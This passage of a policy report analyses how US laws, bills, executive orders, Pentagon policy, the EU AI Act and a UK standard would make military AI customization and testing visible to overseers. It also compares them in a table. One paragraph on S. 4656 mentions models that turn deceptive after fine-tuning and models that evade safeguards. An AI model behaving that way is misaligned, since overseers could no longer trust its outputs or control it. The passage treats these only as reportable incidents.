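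The timetable is slow. The department had until 1 June 2026 to create the team, has until 1 June 2027 to finish the framework, and must assess its major systems by 1 January 2028. A department on schedule would therefore not have a finished framework yet. If the leading model changes every month, as Michael said, about two dozen models will have led between the act's passage and the final deadline.

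The duty to assess existing systems applies only to "major" ones, which the act defines as having at least 500 users a year in the department. This duty does not cover systems used solely for research, development or testing. Maven and GenAI.mil qualify as major. The report-ranking assistant, used by a few dozen analysts, does not, although a missed warning could lead to more deaths than a mistake in a popular chat service. Basumallik and colleagues worry about such cases because some of the most powerful systems may have few users. GenAI.mil users have built over 100,000 custom agents, and if the department assesses GenAI.mil as one system, it could meet its duty without examining any of them.

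The team must brief the defence committees within 30 days of its main milestones, starting with its own creation. Congress can use these briefings to ask, before the team has decided, whether the framework will record rejected labels and failed tests. The act set fewer procedural duties for the AI Futures Steering Committee, which must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 on how to evaluate and govern advanced AI. The department had until 1 April 2026 to establish that committee. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it had done so, and the act does not require the department to tell anyone.

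Section 1513 of the same act requires the Pentagon to develop a framework to protect AI systems from insider threats, poisoned data and tampering by adversaries, and to apply it to contractors through procurement rules or in some similar way. The Pentagon must weigh the framework's benefits against how much it would slow AI development. The framework would therefore cover a saboteur who relabelled every report from the fishing port as routine, but not a contractor who produced the same labels in good faith.

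### Orders that favour speed

The Pentagon's priorities will influence how it carries out these duties. In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik and colleagues think these lines show how officials are likely to strike the balance that section 1513 requires, and that Congress may have to press persistently for a serious analysis.

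Delay can do harm, as it would at the fictional centre, but an order to prefer speed gives officials a reason not to assess the risk of a mistake.

Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, established a voluntary government review of AI models before their release. Because the review takes place before an agency adapts the model, an overseer can learn little from it about the adapted system. A developer might submit a version built for government customers, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov, but the agency would still make its own changes afterwards. At best, the review would produce something like a more independent system card.

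### Contractors who answer to Congress

An overseer who finds the agency's records incomplete would normally turn to the contractor. On 20 November 2026, President Trump signed an order that makes this harder, which Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026) identifies as Executive Order 14438. Federal contractors and subcontractors must now tell the White House and the agency about any congressional request about their work for the executive branch, even one for unprivileged information. They must withhold communications that officials consider privileged.

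A company that disobeys the order could lose its contracts and be shut out of future ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026) reports that the order covers tens of thousands of businesses. It also reports that, in the same week, the White House counsel told agencies to seek his office's approval before agreeing to appear before Congress.

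Suppose a committee asks the centre's contractor how it chose its labels. Executive privilege keeps deliberations within the executive branch confidential, but it is far from absolute. A claim of privilege would probably be weak for 20,000 rows of training data and stronger for the emails in which the programme office explained why it chose 24 hours. Those emails contain the reasoning the reviewer most needs, and the contractor may have the only surviving copy.

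The administration argues that the order protects confidential information and prevents uncoordinated answers from causing duplicate legal disputes. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Threatens Federal Contractors With 'Corporate Death Penalty' for Sharing Information*, procurement law expert Jessica Tillipman believes contractors risk losing government business if they answer a request without telling the administration, and risk contempt proceedings if they defy a valid subpoena without a lawful claim of privilege. No court has yet ruled on the order. The order concerns requests to companies, so it should not affect the notices that statutes require the Pentagon to send. This is a practical argument for having the agency, rather than its contractor, keep the disclosure record.

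### The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act

U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on 2 June 2026. The bill would legally require parts of the disclosure record. Before the Pentagon could deploy a "high-consequence" AI application, an official at or above the level of under secretary would have to confirm in writing that the department had met eight requirements. These include realistic testing, a legal review, logs good enough for later investigations, and continuous monitoring.

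The third requirement is the most relevant. The department would have to document the application's intended missions, operating environments, "target or decision sets", known limitations, failure modes and assumptions. For the centre, one of those assumptions would be that urgent reports are the ones analysts pass on.

The centre would still have overlooked the 2,000-character limit, which nobody remembered. The realistic operational testing required by the bill would be more likely to expose that mistake, so the two duties complement each other. Both apply only "as appropriate to the application", and the approving official would presumably decide what is appropriate.

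The bill would also require the secretary to notify the two armed services committees at least 15 days before a deployment. In "extraordinary circumstances" the secretary could notify them up to 48 hours afterwards, with an explanation. This exception delays the notice without waiving it, which answers the complaint that oversight would hold up a commander in an emergency. The notice would have to describe the application and its mission, summarise the tests, set out key safeguards and limitations, and identify the people accountable for it.

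That list does not include the assumptions or the failure modes, so the department could leave them out of the notice even though it would have to write them down. A committee would receive a summary of the testing. For the centre, that summary could give the 94% and omit the assumption that makes it misleading, which would stay in a file at the Pentagon. The committee could ask for the file, but it might not know there was a reason to.

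The wording on timing creates a larger gap, because the duty arises only before the first operational deployment of a *category* of application. If the department gave notice of its first target-recommendation system in March, it could deploy a second one from another vendor in June without giving notice again. It could also argue that it never has to give notice for this category, because Maven was already in use. This part of the bill also does not require a new notice when an agency changes the base model, the labels or the threshold. The committees would get an annual briefing on how the department was carrying out these rules, but the briefing might not cover such changes.

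Coverage also depends on the secretary. The bill lists several categories that he must designate as high-consequence, including AI that supports lethal targeting through "intelligence fusion or target recommendation". The report-ranking assistant warns of enemy attacks but doesn't recommend targets, so it probably falls outside this category. It would fit better under a general category for systems whose failure risks death, "strategic surprise" or major mission failure, but it would be covered only if the secretary chose to designate it. The bill governs only the Department of Defense, so it doesn't cover systems at the CIA or the FBI.

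The bill would also ban autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions such as systems that defend a base or ship against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision. At least 30 days before fielding an excepted weapon, the secretary would have to send Congress a certification with a summary of the weapon's testing and validation. In the certification, the secretary would also have to report any "substantial modification" to the weapon's algorithms, targets or intended environment since a previous certification.

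This is the bill's only explicit duty to tell Congress about changes to an algorithm. The bill does not define "substantial," so a contractor could say that a new threshold does not change the algorithm, although Lavender's reported history suggests that a threshold can matter more than the code. The certification is due before the department fields a system, and the bill does not clearly require another if engineers alter a weapon already in service.

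The weapons provisions may also cover too much. Their list of exceptions includes semi-autonomous weapons, in which an operator selects the targets, and the bill defines these to include "fire and forget" missiles that home in on a chosen target. Read literally, the bill would require a certification for many ordinary missiles. Committee staff who received dozens of certifications might have less time for the few that describe a new use of AI.

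A separate part of the bill would require developers and suppliers of frontier models to report incidents to the Pentagon, which would have to inform the committees within seven days. The list of incidents reflects an unusually good understanding of how these systems work, and includes unauthorized changes to fine-tuning data, retrieval archives, system prompts, safety filters and test procedures. A company would have to report these changes within 72 hours of discovering them. It would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour, such as deception or evasion of safeguards, that it had not previously disclosed. If a company noticed that fine-tuning had made a model deceptive in the way that researchers have observed, it would therefore have to tell the Pentagon, which would have to tell Congress.

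But most specification decisions are authorized, so they would seldom count as incidents. For example, Congress would learn that a supervisor had added the instruction "Do not speculate" only if she had lacked permission to add it.

The bill has not become law and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Gillibrand or another senator could reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon's contracts, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

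### The unfinished act for fiscal 2027

Some of these ideas could become law sooner through the next NDAA. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* summarises a subcommittee's draft from May 2026. The draft's section 1513, which is unrelated to section 1513 of the previous year's act, would address the gap in Directive 3000.09. It would require the Pentagon to update its policies to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about the use of force. The new policies would set requirements for approval, testing, human involvement, auditability and "rapid revalidation".

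Clark called this a "big change". The draft explicitly covers operational planning, target development and recommendations on which weapon to use, so it would cover Maven. The report-ranking assistant is a borderline case. A warning influences what a commander does, but the centre could argue that sorting the morning's cables is not a decision about force. The reference to revalidation is valuable, but its effect is uncertain because the department would write the requirements itself.

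Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports legislative oversight of these planning tools but warns that Congress may be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improves. That warning would apply less to a rule that required a new test after a change but did not specify what the model may do.

The neighbouring section 1512 would create a framework for rapidly approving and deploying new models on the department's AI platforms, which could leave less time for the revalidation that section 1513 requires. Section 1501, by contrast, would create a programme to report, track and correct AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including those found in development and testing. Its usefulness in addressing hidden assumptions would depend on whether "incident" includes a system that works as designed but performs badly.

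The House and Senate bills would also make *government purpose rights* the default, according to Field (2026) in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. These rights let the government use a contractor's technical data and share it with others who work for the government, but not for commercial purposes. If the rule extended to training data and labels, it would help the centre show its contractor's files to a cleared reviewer. It is not certain that the rule would extend that far, because the provisions are part of a "right to repair" reform meant to let the military fix its own equipment. The Senate's version is narrower and does not address how the rights would pass down to subcontractors, one of which may have done the fine-tuning.

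Neither version is law. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October the Senate's text was still the one its armed services committee had approved, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compared with the House bill in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House committee, has since cast doubt on whether the main right-to-repair reforms will survive (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*). Congress was still negotiating the final text on 28 November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*), so the AI sections could change or disappear.

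### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act is far more detailed than any American law on AI, but Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification", whether a public body or a private company operates them. A European version of the fictional centre could therefore fine-tune a commercial model solely for national security use without having to give anyone documentation under the Act. If a police force later used the same assistant to sort tips about burglaries, the exclusion would not cover that use. The model's developer may still have duties under the Act for the general-purpose model it sells to the public in Europe.

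The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard calls for government departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use, including how each tool works and why the department wanted it. These records resemble the public tier of a disclosure record. The standard is government policy, not a statute, and has exemptions, including one for national security. An exemption from publishing makes sense for the centre. But the standard provides only for disclosure to the public, so if a tool is exempt, nobody else receives a record of it under the standard, even people with security clearance.

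### The instruments compared

The table gives the position at the end of November 2026.

| Instrument | Does it reach customization, fine-tuning and validation? | Who receives the information? | Can officials waive or avoid it? | Is it binding and in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | Partly, through risk assessment and independent evaluation | Mainly the agency | Yes, with wide discretion | Status uncertain |
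| Fiscal 2026 act, sections 6602 and 6603 | Evaluation and benchmarks, in general terms | Mainly the agency | Model contract terms are optional | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Testing and software changes, for weapons only | Senior Pentagon officials | Yes, for urgent military need | Yes, as department policy |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1061 | No, only the fact that officials waived the directive | Congressional defence committees | Notice may follow the waiver by 30 days | Yes |
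| DoDM 5000.101 | Operational testing | Testers and DOT&E | The department can revise it | Yes, as department policy |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1533 | Yes, if the framework defines its terms well | The department, with briefings to the defence committees | Required assessments omit systems with under 500 users | Yes, but the framework is not due until June 2027 |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1513 | Tampering with data, but not honest mistakes | The department, with a status update to the defence committees | Officials weigh it against delay | Yes |
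| Pentagon AI memorandum (January 2026) | No, it sets speed as a priority | Nobody outside the department | The secretary can change it | Yes, as department policy |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | No, only the model before release | Government reviewers | Developers can decline | In force, but voluntary |
| Executive Order 14438 (November 2026) | No, it governs contractors' answers to Congress | The White House and the agency, before Congress | Not by contractors | Yes, but untested in court |
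| S. 4656 | Assumptions, testing and some changes to weapons | Armed services committees, mostly in summary | Notice can come 48 hours late, and the secretary designates some categories | No, only a bill |
| House bill for fiscal 2027, section 1513 | Testing and revalidation, including for decision support | The Pentagon's new policy would settle this | The Pentagon's new policy would settle this | No, Congress is still negotiating |
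| EU AI Act | No, if the use is exclusively for defence or national security | Nobody, for such uses | They are outside its scope | Yes, for other uses |
| UK transparency standard | In outline | The public | National security exemption | Yes, as government policy |
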